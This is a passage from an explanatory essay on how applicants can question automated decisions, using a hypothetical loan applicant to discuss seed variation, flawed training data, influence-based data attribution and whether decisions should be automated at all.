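These models are now old and small, and newer results are mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different random seeds gave to the next fragment of text. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, while smaller ones never recovered their earlier agreement. This suggests that size helps models agree, at least when predicting text.

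Even large models seem to vary with the random seed when developers adapt them to a particular task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers adapted a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and ran the same training three times with different seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change they tested in the data or the training method. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, but all three versions always reasoned in Greek and at similar lengths. Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely, but they show that a seed can greatly affect one behaviour and leave another unchanged.

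A model's safety can also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions of each model it studied. In the most extreme case, a small language model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, although some of that gap came from randomness in how the model generates answers.

If Mara's lender used a neural network, she could ask the lender to repeat the training with ten seeds and report her conflict ratio across the ten versions. If the versions give different estimates for her, the lender could average them or collect records that settle the question, such as records of people who stayed in a job but moved house. She should also ask how the lender chose the version it uses, because a person may have made that choice even though the versions differ by chance. For example, the lender may have trained ten versions and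 kept the one with the fewest errors on self-employed applicants.

### Why training works at all

Räz discusses two broader questions about neural networks in general. One is why gradient descent finds good parameters. The error of a large network is like a landscape with many valleys, and a procedure that only moves downhill could get stuck in a shallow one. In practice, gradient descent often reaches the lowest error or comes near it.

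Mathematicians can explain this for some very simple networks. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is to leave the input unchanged. Its error is (ab − 1)². This is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0, so the landscape has more than one valley. The slope is zero only where ab = 1, which gives no error, or where a and b are both 0. A slight increase in both numbers from 0 reduces the error, so that point isn't a valley, and training has no shallow valley to get stuck in.

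As with the theorems about what networks can represent, Räz says such results show how training could succeed in a simplified network, but not whether large networks succeed for the same reason. Researchers have since extended some of them to deeper and more realistic networks.

The other question is why large networks generalise, or do well on cases they weren't fitted to. Many have far more parameters than training examples, so one would expect them to fit chance features of those examples and fail on new ones. Räz reports several promising proposals, many from statistical learning theory, and suggests that the answer may also depend on the kinds of data networks work well on. He considered both questions open in 2024. On a related question, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines how much a trained network's performance still depends on its initial parameter values.

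Neither answer would help Mara much now. Her lender's formula has three parameters and, if the records are varied enough, one best setting, so neither puzzle applies to it. Even if the lender used a large network, she couldn't work out whether it was right about her from a theory of why such networks usually do well on new cases.

Räz suggests that a theory of generalisation might help indirectly, by showing when networks rely on misleading patterns in their data. A regulator could use it to decide when to trust a good test result. Until such a theory exists, a lender can't cite theory to show that its network is reliable for applicants unlike those in its records. If Mara is self-employed and few past borrowers were, she should ask how well the network predicted repayment for those few.

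## Questioning the training data

Even if Mara accepts the lender's target and its measure of error, she can question the old loan records the lender used to fit the formula. Suppose her 0.80 reflects 50 past borrowers with incomes and debts like hers, 40 of whom repaid. She can ask who these people were and who is missing, who recorded the ten defaults, and what happened to similar applicants the lender turned away. She can also ask whether the loans are too old to be a guide, and whether the lender obtained the records lawfully and fairly.

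### Missing people and wrong entries

A lender can lose half its files at random without biasing its estimates, but the estimates can be biased if the reason files are missing is related to repayment. Perhaps the lender deleted the files of everyone who paid off a loan early, including 50 borrowers like Mara. The full records would then show 90 repayments out of 100, and she would get the loan. Checking the 50 remaining files would not reveal the deletion, because they would all be correct. Someone would have to compare the number of files with the number of loans in the lender's accounts.

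Wrong entries are easier to find. If six of the ten borrowers recorded as defaulting had paid, but a clerk had credited their payments to the wrong accounts, the correct repayment rate would be 46 out of 50, or 0.92, and the lender should approve Mara. She has a reason to look for mistakes among the ten defaults, but the lender should check the 40 recorded repayments too. If two of those borrowers had defaulted, the rate after both corrections would be 44 out of 50, or 0.88, and the refusal would stand.

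The lender also has to find out how many files contain the mistake. It fitted three parameters to all its loans, so if it has thousands of loans, correcting six files will hardly change the formula. If the clerk made the same mistake throughout, correcting every file and refitting could raise many applicants' estimates. If not, Mara's complaint is that a linear formula underestimates people like her, which is an objection to the model rather than the data.

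Some entries in training data are judgements, which nobody can check against a record such as a bank statement. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that its 315 inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as comments on people's appearance. The fraud label in the training data covered unintentional breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones.

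### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by lending to her. Suppose 200 people like Mara applied over the years, and loan officers approved 50, of whom 40 repaid. Nobody knows how many of the other 150 would have repaid. If all 200 had received loans, the repayment rate could have been anywhere from 0.20 (40 out of 200) to 0.95 (190 out of 200).

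If the officers picked applicants more or less at random, 0.80 is a fair estimate for Mara. If they were good at spotting reliable people using information that isn't in the files, the 50 were better risks than most, and 0.80 is too high for her. If they favoured their friends over better risks, 0.80 is too low. An applicant who asks how the officers chose may therefore get an answer that weakens her own case.

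A strict cut-off makes the gap worse. Now that the lender refuses everyone below 0.90, it collects no new records of people like Mara. It finds out when someone it lends to defaults, but not when someone it refuses would have repaid. It could approve a few applicants below the cut-off at random to see whether they repay. At an estimate of 0.80, it expects to lose 1,000 euros on each loan, so 100 test loans would cost it about 100,000 euros, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't pay.

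Rotterdam had a similar problem, since it knew the outcome only for people it had investigated. An article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city trained its model on 12,707 previous investigations and used it to score all its roughly 30,000 recipients. Lighthouse Reports says the training data were unrepresentative of recipients in general. The model could learn what distinguished investigated people from one another, but those patterns may not hold for people the city had never investigated. Checking a random sample of recipients would have given the city better data, but it could also have subjected people nobody suspected to intrusive home visits, in some of which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

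### Records that have gone out of date

Complete and correct records can still describe a population that has since changed. Loan records lag because a lender can't be certain who has repaid a five-year loan until five years later. The lender can use newer data if it counts defaults in the first year instead, but the model will then predict early default rather than whether the loan is eventually repaid.

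Discarding old records also leaves fewer from which to estimate the repayment rate. Suppose 30 of the 50 borrowers got their loans before the lender began checking payslips, and 22 of those 30 repaid. Of the 20 borrowers since then, 18 repaid. The recent rate of 0.90 is enough for a loan, but one more default among those 20 would lower it to 0.85. Mara can reasonably ask when the lender last compared its predictions with what borrowers did, and whether it has refitted the formula since.

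### A formula built on a fifth of its records

A court case in the US state of Idaho shows how much examining the data can change the assessment of a system. The state paid for care that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. Each year an assessor filled in a form about each participant's needs, and software used the form to calculate a budget. The software worked much like Mara's formula. For one participant, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments of this kind to reach a total.

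When the state cut their budgets, participants sued. It called the formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them. A court order, the *Preliminary Injunction*, then included the data behind the formula in a list of material for the state to provide. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state had built the tool:

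- It started with the records of 3,512 participants from 2009 and 2010.
- It discarded about 1,300 of these because they were plainly erroneous.
- Of the rest, 643 had an identification number that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, such as one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million.
- It loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733.

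The formula therefore rested on 21% of the original records. (The court says that 66% went unused, apparently counting from the records left after the first discard.)

The state replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. This reasonably answers the concern that 733 records are too few, but it doesn't address which records were lost. The state's own analyst had found that one region was substantially under-represented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. The court added that the many known errors indicated that there were also substantial unknown errors and a lack of quality control.

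The state's staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for up to 10% or 15% of participants. Human reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they checked, although those budgets may have been worse than most. The state knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. It argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, and the court answered that this did not help the hundreds whose budgets were too low.

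The court concluded that these facts raised serious questions about the tool's reliability. The ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) reports that the judge ordered substantial additional safeguards in the case, which also concerned the state's notices and appeals.

### Tracing a prediction to particular records

A lender with thousands of files needs to know which to check first. The direct method is to remove one record, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. For the 50 borrowers on their own, the estimate that minimises squared error is their average, 0.80. Removing one defaulter raises it to 40/49, or 0.816, while removing one borrower who repaid lowers it to 39/49, or 0.796. A single default therefore affects Mara's estimate about four times as much as a single repayment.

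Retraining a large model once for every record would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs only the model already trained. If there are n records, removing record z changes the parameters θ by roughly

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ).

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the slope of the error on record z. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average error, which measure how sharply that error curves around the fitted parameters. A record has more influence when the slope of its error is steep and the other records constrain the parameters only weakly. For one of the defaulters, the error at an estimate q is q², so the slope at 0.80 is 1.6, and H is 2. The formula gives 1.6/(50 × 2), or 0.016, almost exactly what retraining gives. In larger models, Koh and Liang combine this result with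 the slope of the error on the prediction in question to score every training record.

The derivation assumes that training found the parameters with the lowest average error, and that the error has second derivatives and is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The calculation for the 50 borrowers meets these conditions, but the shortcut is accurate only for small changes. Adding the scores for the six wrong defaults to 0.80 gives 0.80 + 6 × 0.016 = 0.896, and the lender would refuse Mara. Removing those defaults and retraining gives 40/44, or 0.909, and the lender would approve her. The lender can therefore use influence scores to choose which files to open, but it should correct those files and retrain the model before it decides.

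Koh and Liang found that the shortcut closely matched retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Neural networks usually break its assumptions, but for a small one that had not finished training, they still found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes. However, they continued training from the existing parameters rather than from scratch, so this test left out most of the variation that comes from the random seed.

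They also showed how the method can help find a gap in the data. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict readmission to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four, of whom three had been. A model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The reason was hard to see from its parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when the researchers traced one of the wrong predictions back to the training data, they found that each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

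However, influence scores exist only for records in the data. The scores pointed to the four remaining children, but someone who didn't know about the other 20 would still have had to suspect that children were missing.

The method is more directly useful for finding wrong entries. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam. They found the false labels faster by checking the most influential emails first than by starting with those with the largest errors or checking at random.

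### Tracing the answers of language models

Someone questioning a large language model's answer may want to know which of a vast number of training texts led to it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) addresses the simpler problem of finding where the same words appear in the training data. It presents a tool for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow, much as a dictionary sorts its entries, so a computer can find a phrase without reading everything. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows documents containing them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 4.5 seconds.

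Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that these documents caused the answer. The model might have produced the same phrase without a particular document, because thousands of others made the same point. OLMoTrace can also miss the true source when it doesn't match word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that if someone renames the variables in code, OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first for longer passages.

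Similarity in meaning isn't the same as influence either. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, *LoRIF* (2026) compared texts that the model represented as similar to a query with texts chosen by influence methods. Training the model for one more step on the similar texts did much less to raise the probability of the answer than training it on the texts chosen by influence methods. Similarly, Koh and Liang had found that some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

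To show influence, researchers have to check what happens when the model trains without the texts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed sentences about particular facts or grammatical patterns from a training collection. They trained one model on the full collection and another on what was left, and kept the questions that only the first model got right. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were of the kind they had removed. The best results were:

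| What the researchers removed | Share of the top ten that was of this kind |
|---|---|
| Sentences such as "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Sentences with words such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

For the Wikipedia facts, one method mostly returned sentences that mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues argue that many of these sentences are still indirectly relevant, which is plausible because a model can learn a fact from scattered evidence. But someone who wanted to know where a model got a false statement about her would rarely find the sentence that contained it. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained them with only one random seed.

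Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided some of this uncertainty by teaching made-up facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, so that no other text could be the source. A method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. This is worrying because real training data repeat most facts many times.

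Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to two features of the usual calculation. It averages over a whole document, although the evidence lies in a few words. It also multiplies the slope for each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the word that states the fact keeps only a hundredth of its weight. When the researchers dropped this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of the right documents that the methods recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

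Influence methods can also beat a plain word search, as *DATE-LM* (2025) found once the researchers had changed the labels so that shared words no longer revealed the answer. But methods still disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports the claim they want to make. A developer who says that a document did or didn't affect an answer should therefore have chosen the method beforehand, and back up an important claim by retraining the model without the document.

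### What documentation can and cannot reveal

Most people will never see the training data, so they depend on descriptions of it. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made the dataset, who is in it, how they collected and labelled the data, what they removed, and which uses it suits. If Mara's lender provided a datasheet, she could learn which years the loans came from, how many files the lender had discarded, and that it has no outcomes for people it refused.

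The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's July 2025 template asks providers to list the main datasets and the internet domains from which they collected the most text. A reader might learn from the summary that a developer used a certain forum, but not whether her own posts were included or affected any answer. The rule also wouldn't cover a formula like the one Mara's lender uses.

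A datasheet can contain only what its writers know. When Idaho's software rejected 265 of the 998 records, the state didn't find out why. A later analysis showed that the rejected records lacked crucial assessment data. A datasheet from the time might usefully have stated that 733 records remained, but it couldn't have given the reason for the rejections. A general description also can't show which defaults the lender recorded wrongly or how much they affected Mara's estimate, so someone has to check the individual files.

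### The people in the data

The 50 past borrowers can also question the training data, although the lender is not deciding anything about them now. They gave their details to get a loan, and the lender then used those details to set terms for strangers. They can ask whether it had the right to do this, even if every prediction is accurate. The six who repaid their loans but are recorded as defaulters also have a reason to want their files corrected, whatever happens to Mara.

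Research on explanation has paid little attention to people in this position. Vatn and Mikalef, in *Explainable AI (XAI) in a societal citizen perspective*, point out that it usually addresses developers, experts and customers, and they propose adding citizens. Their example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In May and June 2024, Meta told users that it would train AI models on their personal information. It didn't ask for consent but said they had a right to object, and several critics said objecting was difficult. In mid-June Meta postponed the plan at the request of the Irish data protection authority, but it went ahead and trained on Europeans' public posts in 2025.

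A right to object protects a person's control over her information, but it gives her little power over the model. Withdrawing one of the 50 loan records changes the estimate for Mara by less than 0.02, and withdrawing one post from trillions of words has a much smaller effect. Objections can also harm other people. If ten of the 40 borrowers who repaid withdrew their records, the repayment rate would fall to 30 out of 40, or 0.75, and Mara would be further from getting a loan.

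A person's wish to check the training data can conflict with the privacy of the people it describes. Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its model but refused to share the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found that the city had accidentally included real rows of data about welfare recipients in the file behind the charts. The rows had no names, and the journalists decided to use them in the public interest and delete them after publication. They relied on the rows to test how the model treated different groups.

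A lender can avoid relying on this kind of accident. Idaho estimated that replacing the personal identifiers in its data would take about 160 hours, which is modest for a programme with some 3,600 participants. Mara needs someone independent of the lender to compare the ten defaulters' files with the payments it received, check some of the repayments in the same way, and tell her the corrected rate, which can be done without telling her who the defaulters were.

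## Whether it is appropriate to ask why a decision is automated

Suppose an independent checker finds nothing wrong with the ten defaulters' files, and Mara accepts the formula, the target and the cut-off. She can still ask why the lender automates the decision. Räz thinks people can and should question even the fact that anyone makes such decisions. The lender might reply that Mara's question isn't a proper one about a machine learning system. Whether the lender is right depends partly on what she means.

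### Three questions in one

Her question could mean any of these, and each has its own contrast:

| Question | The alternative | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the lender select among applicants at all? | It lends to everyone | The loans on offer |
| Why does it select by a prediction? | It selects by a fixed rule, or by need | The lender has to turn some people down |
| Why does a machine apply the prediction? | A loan officer looks at the estimate and decides | The formula and its estimate |

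The lender selects because each default costs it 9,000 euros. If a public fund paid for every default, the cut-off would fall to 0. The lender would then have no financial reason to refuse anyone, though it might still want to protect people from debts they can't repay. Other organisations select because they have too little to go around. A city with 1,000 applicants and money for 400 rent grants has to select unless it makes the grants smaller or finds more money.

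Comparing the prediction with a simple rule shows why the lender uses it. If the lender approved everyone whose debts were less than half their income, Mara would get the loan, because she owes 12 thousand and half her income is 15 thousand. The lender could answer that only 88% of past borrowers who met this condition repaid, so it would expect to lose an average of 0.2 thousand per loan (0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 9). That is a good answer if the lender wants to make a profit, but the city couldn't defend its grants in the same way if they exist to help the people who need them most.

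An officer who calculated the same 0.80 by hand and applied the same cut-off would also refuse Mara. Using an officer makes a difference only if the officer may depart from the formula, for instance when Mara shows a contract for a better-paid job. So the lender has to explain why it doesn't allow such exceptions. Its reason may be that officers take too long or make exceptions for their friends.

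A lender can answer one of these questions and appear to have answered them all. For example, a lender who says "The formula is faster than our officers" has given a reason to use a machine, but not a reason to select applicants by predicted repayment.

### Three ways to automate a loan

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three forms of automation. Mara's lender could have used any of them.

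An organization may have automated a decision by putting an existing rule into software, such as a lender's rule that debts must be less than half of income. This needs no machine learning and makes decisions more consistent, but the software may not match the rule. If the rule doesn't say whether a student loan counts as debt, a programmer has to decide, and so makes lending policy. Bugs can also do great harm. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud because of flawed software. Such software also can only use facts it has a field for. For example, in one system for deciding who should get a caregiver, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

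The lender could instead have trained a model to imitate its loan officers. They approved 50 of the 200 past applicants like Mara, so the model would give her a 0.25 chance of approval. That figure reflects the officers' past decisions, whereas the 0.80 reflects how often people like her repaid. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that such models can be too much like people and also too different from them. The model would copy the officers' favouritism while looking objective. It might also match their decisions for the wrong reasons, as an essay-grading program might reward sophisticated vocabulary instead of sound arguments.

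The lender actually learned its criteria from records of who repaid. The chapter calls this predictive optimisation, which means learning from data to predict an outcome and then using the prediction to make decisions about people. One advantage is that the decision-maker has to name a target, which others can then dispute, whereas handwritten rules can leave the aim unclear. For example, the chapter cites research on US housing authorities that put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely stated their reasons.

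The main drawback is that one target can rarely capture several aims. A college that admitted the applicants with the highest predicted grades would favour people who take easy classes and ignore what applicants would add to campus life. A feature can also predict well and still be unfair to hold against someone. Many US states limit how much weight car insurers can give to events such as the death of a spouse. If Mara had borrowed her 12 thousand after such a death, the lender's formula would treat that debt like any other.

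Predictive optimisation automates the making of the criteria, so having an officer apply the formula by hand would not change them. An applicant who thinks her debt shouldn't count against her should therefore ask why the lender uses a prediction to select borrowers, while one whose form had no space for an important fact should ask why a machine applies the criteria.

### Legitimacy and other kinds of fairness

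Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use "legitimacy" to mean whether it is morally justifiable to use an automated method for a given decision at all. They hold that this question comes before other fairness questions, such as whether errors fall evenly across groups. If a government uses facial analysis to oppress people, making the software equally accurate for every race doesn't make that use legitimate. It may make things worse, because the government can then present the system as fair.

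Asking first whether a decision should be automated makes sense when judging a system, but it would be a mistake to delay every repair until that question is settled. In the US health care case, changing the prediction target removed most of the measured bias, without anyone first having to establish whether a program should choose patients. It is also hard to judge whether automation is justifiable without knowing how often the system is wrong, and about whom.

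Not every system needs this scrutiny. Mistakes by a bank's card fraud model usually cost the customer little, and in the United States a customer's liability is capped at $50 under certain conditions. Refusing someone a loan can do much more harm. The chapter suggests that private firms need legitimacy too, and need it more as they gain power over people.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, give another reason to look beyond the model. They argue that explaining why a model has the rules it does requires explaining how people developed it, as well as the model itself. People usually judge by intuition whether a model's rules are acceptable. This works for debt, because anyone can see why it might affect repayment. But suppose the lender's formula also added 0.03 for applying before noon. Mara could understand that rule and still not know whether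 it was a fair reason to turn her down. Machine learning is often useful because it finds patterns that nobody expected, so this problem won't be rare. Mara would have to ask whether anyone at the lender had looked for a reason behind the pattern, and why the lender was willing to refuse people without having found one.

There are at least four objections to asking why the lender automates. None of them defeats the question, though three of them narrow it.

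### Explanation and justification

Suppose the lender automated because an officer costs it 60 euros per file and the formula costs almost nothing. That explains the choice, but Mara probably wants to know whether that reason is good enough. A critic could say she is therefore asking for a justification rather than an explanation, which is outside the scope of research on explaining machine learning.

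The reason a decision was automated may differ from what justifies automating it. A lender might automate only because its competitors had, and still be justified if the formula turned out to be cheaper and more accurate than its officers. Another lender might think hard about the choice and get it wrong. But a request for a justification is still a why-question on van Fraassen's account. Such a request also fits the research field, since according to Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI treats explanations as a way for people to assess whether an automated decision is justified.

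The lender's actual motive is also useful evidence. If the lender says it automated for accuracy, but its internal papers discuss only the 60 euros, Mara can ask whether anyone compared the formula's accuracy with the officers'.

The critic is partly right, because no method applied to the formula can answer the applicant's question. LIME and SHAP can show how much her debts mattered, but only people at the lender can explain why they wanted a formula. She then has to judge whether their reasons are good.

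### Policy and machine learning

A data scientist might say that all this concerns lending policy rather than machine learning, because the lender could have put the same three numbers into a spreadsheet in 1995 and would have owed applicants the same answers. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan partly agree. They say that many of the dangers people blame on machine learning come from software in general.

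The available technology affects which policies an organisation adopts. Predictive optimisation needs a recorded outcome, so it favours aims that someone has already measured. Police forces have no record of all crimes, so they often predict arrests instead, although many crimes never lead to one. A college with five aims, but good records only for grades, will find it easiest to predict grades. When the choice of method influences the policy in this way, the people who chose the method should be able to defend the result.

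Automation can affect whether an organisation selects among people at all. *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), points out that relying on machines alone makes each further use of a state power cheaper. Rotterdam's fraud model scored all of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. If caseworkers had spent half an hour on each file, they would have needed about 15,000 hours, and the city might well have decided that it didn't need to screen everyone.

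So the objection is strongest against asking why the lender selects among applicants at all, because lenders did that long before they had computers. It also shows that Mara should ask the managers who set the policy.

### Where the questions stop

Every answer to a why-question can be followed by another why-question. The lender uses a formula because it is cheaper than an officer. It wants to save money so that it can charge less interest and attract customers. By this point Mara is asking about the purpose of business, and the answers will not help her with her loan.

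If this made her question improper, it would make every other question improper too. Asking why debt has a weight of 0.05 leads to the old loans, then to the recession in which the lender made them, and then to the causes of the recession, but nobody concludes that an applicant shouldn't ask about the weight.

It is sensible to stop asking why when the next answer couldn't change what Mara or the lender should do. If she agrees that cheaper loans are worth having, she doesn't need to know why the lender wants customers. She may still want to know whether the lender lowered its interest rates, since that would show whether its reason was genuine. This reasonably limits how much the lender has to answer, but doesn't excuse it from answering at all.

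Sometimes nobody has a reason for automating the decision. Perhaps a manager bought the software years ago, and no one has since asked whether the lender should still use it. Asking is still useful, because Mara learns that the lender can't currently justify its choice.

### Whether people face the same demand

Officers' minds are opaque too. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people expect more transparency from algorithms than they could ever get from human decision-makers. Their argument runs roughly like this:

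1. People often can't give an accurate account of how they reached a decision.
2. We nevertheless accept their decisions if they give reasons of the ordinary kind, in terms of what they believed and what they were trying to achieve.
3. We don't ask them to describe what happened in their brains.
4. So we should ask for the same kind of reasons from algorithms, and not for an account of their inner structure.

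Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a double standard is right in some situations, and that algorithms should then meet the higher standard. There is at least one good reason to agree. If an officer says that Mara's debts are too high, Mara can guess fairly well how the officer would treat someone with slightly smaller debts, because people share much common sense. A neural network whose decision came with the same explanation might treat that applicant in a way no officer would. A lender may also apply one network to thousands of people before anyone notices the problem.

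Organisations do ask people for reasons, which is a further problem for Zerilli and his colleagues' comparison. Strandburg (2019) argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* that they do so because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Nobody expects the reasons to record accurately what the decision-maker thought. But an officer who has to write down why she refused Mara must find a reason that her manager would accept, and Mara can check it against the facts.

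Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that what an automated procedure offers applicants should be compared with what the old procedure offered them, not with a single person's judgement. Banks, employers and universities rarely let one person decide about loans, jobs or places as she sees fit. They have written rules, several people with set roles, and often a way to challenge the result. When a lender automates, it replaces some of that procedure.

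Even if people and machines should meet exactly the same standard, Mara may still ask why the lender automated its decision. The debate about double standards is mostly about how much an organisation should reveal about how it reached a decision, whereas Mara is asking why it chose to reach decisions that way. If the lender used officers instead, equal treatment would entitle her to ask why it trusted their judgement when a formula might do better.

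### A right to a human decision

If the lender has no good answer, should Mara be entitled to have a person decide? Many governments have endorsed something like this for important decisions. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them, and says the supporters govern most of the world's population. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law already contains a version of this right. According to Shany (2023), people have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. A right to a human decision seems to have the political support, so the dispute is mainly about the moral claims.

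Huq tests those claims for decisions by the state and finds them all inadequate. He first argues that every machine decision already has a human element, because people choose the data, the target and the design of every such system. The right therefore has content only if it means that a person judges the case after the machine has classified it.

The most attractive argument for asking why a decision is automated is that people can take in facts the machine doesn't have. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* notes that humans can respond to new arguments and change their minds in ways that a mechanical process can't. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

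Huq replies that we should consider everyone a reviewer would see, not only people like Catherine Taylor. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and the people who appeal may be those with the most money or education, whether or not they have a good case. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 appeal. If a reviewer overturns 60 of the wrong refusals and 72 of the right ones, the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 112 (the 40 remaining wrong refusals plus 72 wrong approvals).

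This argument depends on counting the two kinds of mistake equally, and they may not be equally bad. If wrongly refusing a family is three times as bad as wrongly accepting one, the review reduces the total harm from 300 to 3 × 40 + 72 = 192. Huq would answer that a benefit given to someone who doesn't qualify could have gone to someone who does. That is a strong point when the number of homes is fixed, but a much weaker one when the state could pay everyone who qualifies. So whether human review is worth having can depend on why the state is selecting among people.

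Huq also cites criminal sentencing in the United States. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow federal sentencing guidelines, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This is good evidence that discretion makes decisions less consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse, since consistent sentences can all be too harsh.

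Other defenders of the right appeal to dignity. Huq answers that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger judge you in a few minutes, and that some welfare applicants might prefer a machine. He may be right about some of them, but that is a reason to let people choose, which a right they can waive would do. He is more convincing on the worry that automation gives states and large companies too much power. Individual appeals do little to limit that power, because each person can contest only her own case.

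A right to a human decision is also easy to satisfy on paper. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefits and cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. The tool would analyze the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling, with supporting analysis, for a human referee to review. A referee who agreed could sign the document, but one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. That gives a busy referee a reason to agree. The claimant would get a ruling with reasons and a person's signature, though perhaps no person had worked through those reasons.

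Some legal scholars think it is entirely misguided to demand a human decision-maker. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most firmly on human involvement when the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses Huq's suggestion that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and says the public may eventually prefer machines for some government decisions.

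But anyone who insists on the better decision-maker has to compare the two, and an organisation that has done so can tell people why it chose a machine. Huq thinks that machines shouldn't decide when there is no suitable outcome to predict or when the decision calls for a moral judgement. Where they do decide, he would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that doesn't rest on flawed training data and that respects due process, privacy and equality. To apply his limits, someone has to ask what the machine is predicting and why a prediction is a suitable basis for the decision. So even those who reject a right to a human decision have reason to want Mara's question answered. Her lender could probably satisfy Huq's limits, because it can record and predict repayment. The city would find this harder if it used a formula to decide which of its 1,000 applicants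 most deserved a rent grant.

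## Testing the case for automating a decision

An organisation that automates a decision usually claims that this gives better results than some other way of deciding. People inside or outside the organisation can test that claim, preferably before anyone builds the system. The test has five steps:

1. State the goal without mentioning prediction or software. "Lend without losing money" is a goal, while "predict who will default" is already a method.
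2. Name the alternatives, including no selection at all, a simple rule, human judgement, and a mix of these.
3. Compare what would happen under each alternative, rather than how accurate the predictions are.
4. Count the mistakes under each alternative and work out who bears them.
5. Write down, before any results come in, which result would stop the project.

### A lender that could lend to everyone

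Suppose a lender other than Mara's has so far lent to everyone who applied. Last year, 880 of its 1,000 applicants repaid and 120 defaulted. It gains €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €3,000 on each default, so it made 880 × €1,000 − 120 × €3,000 = €520,000.

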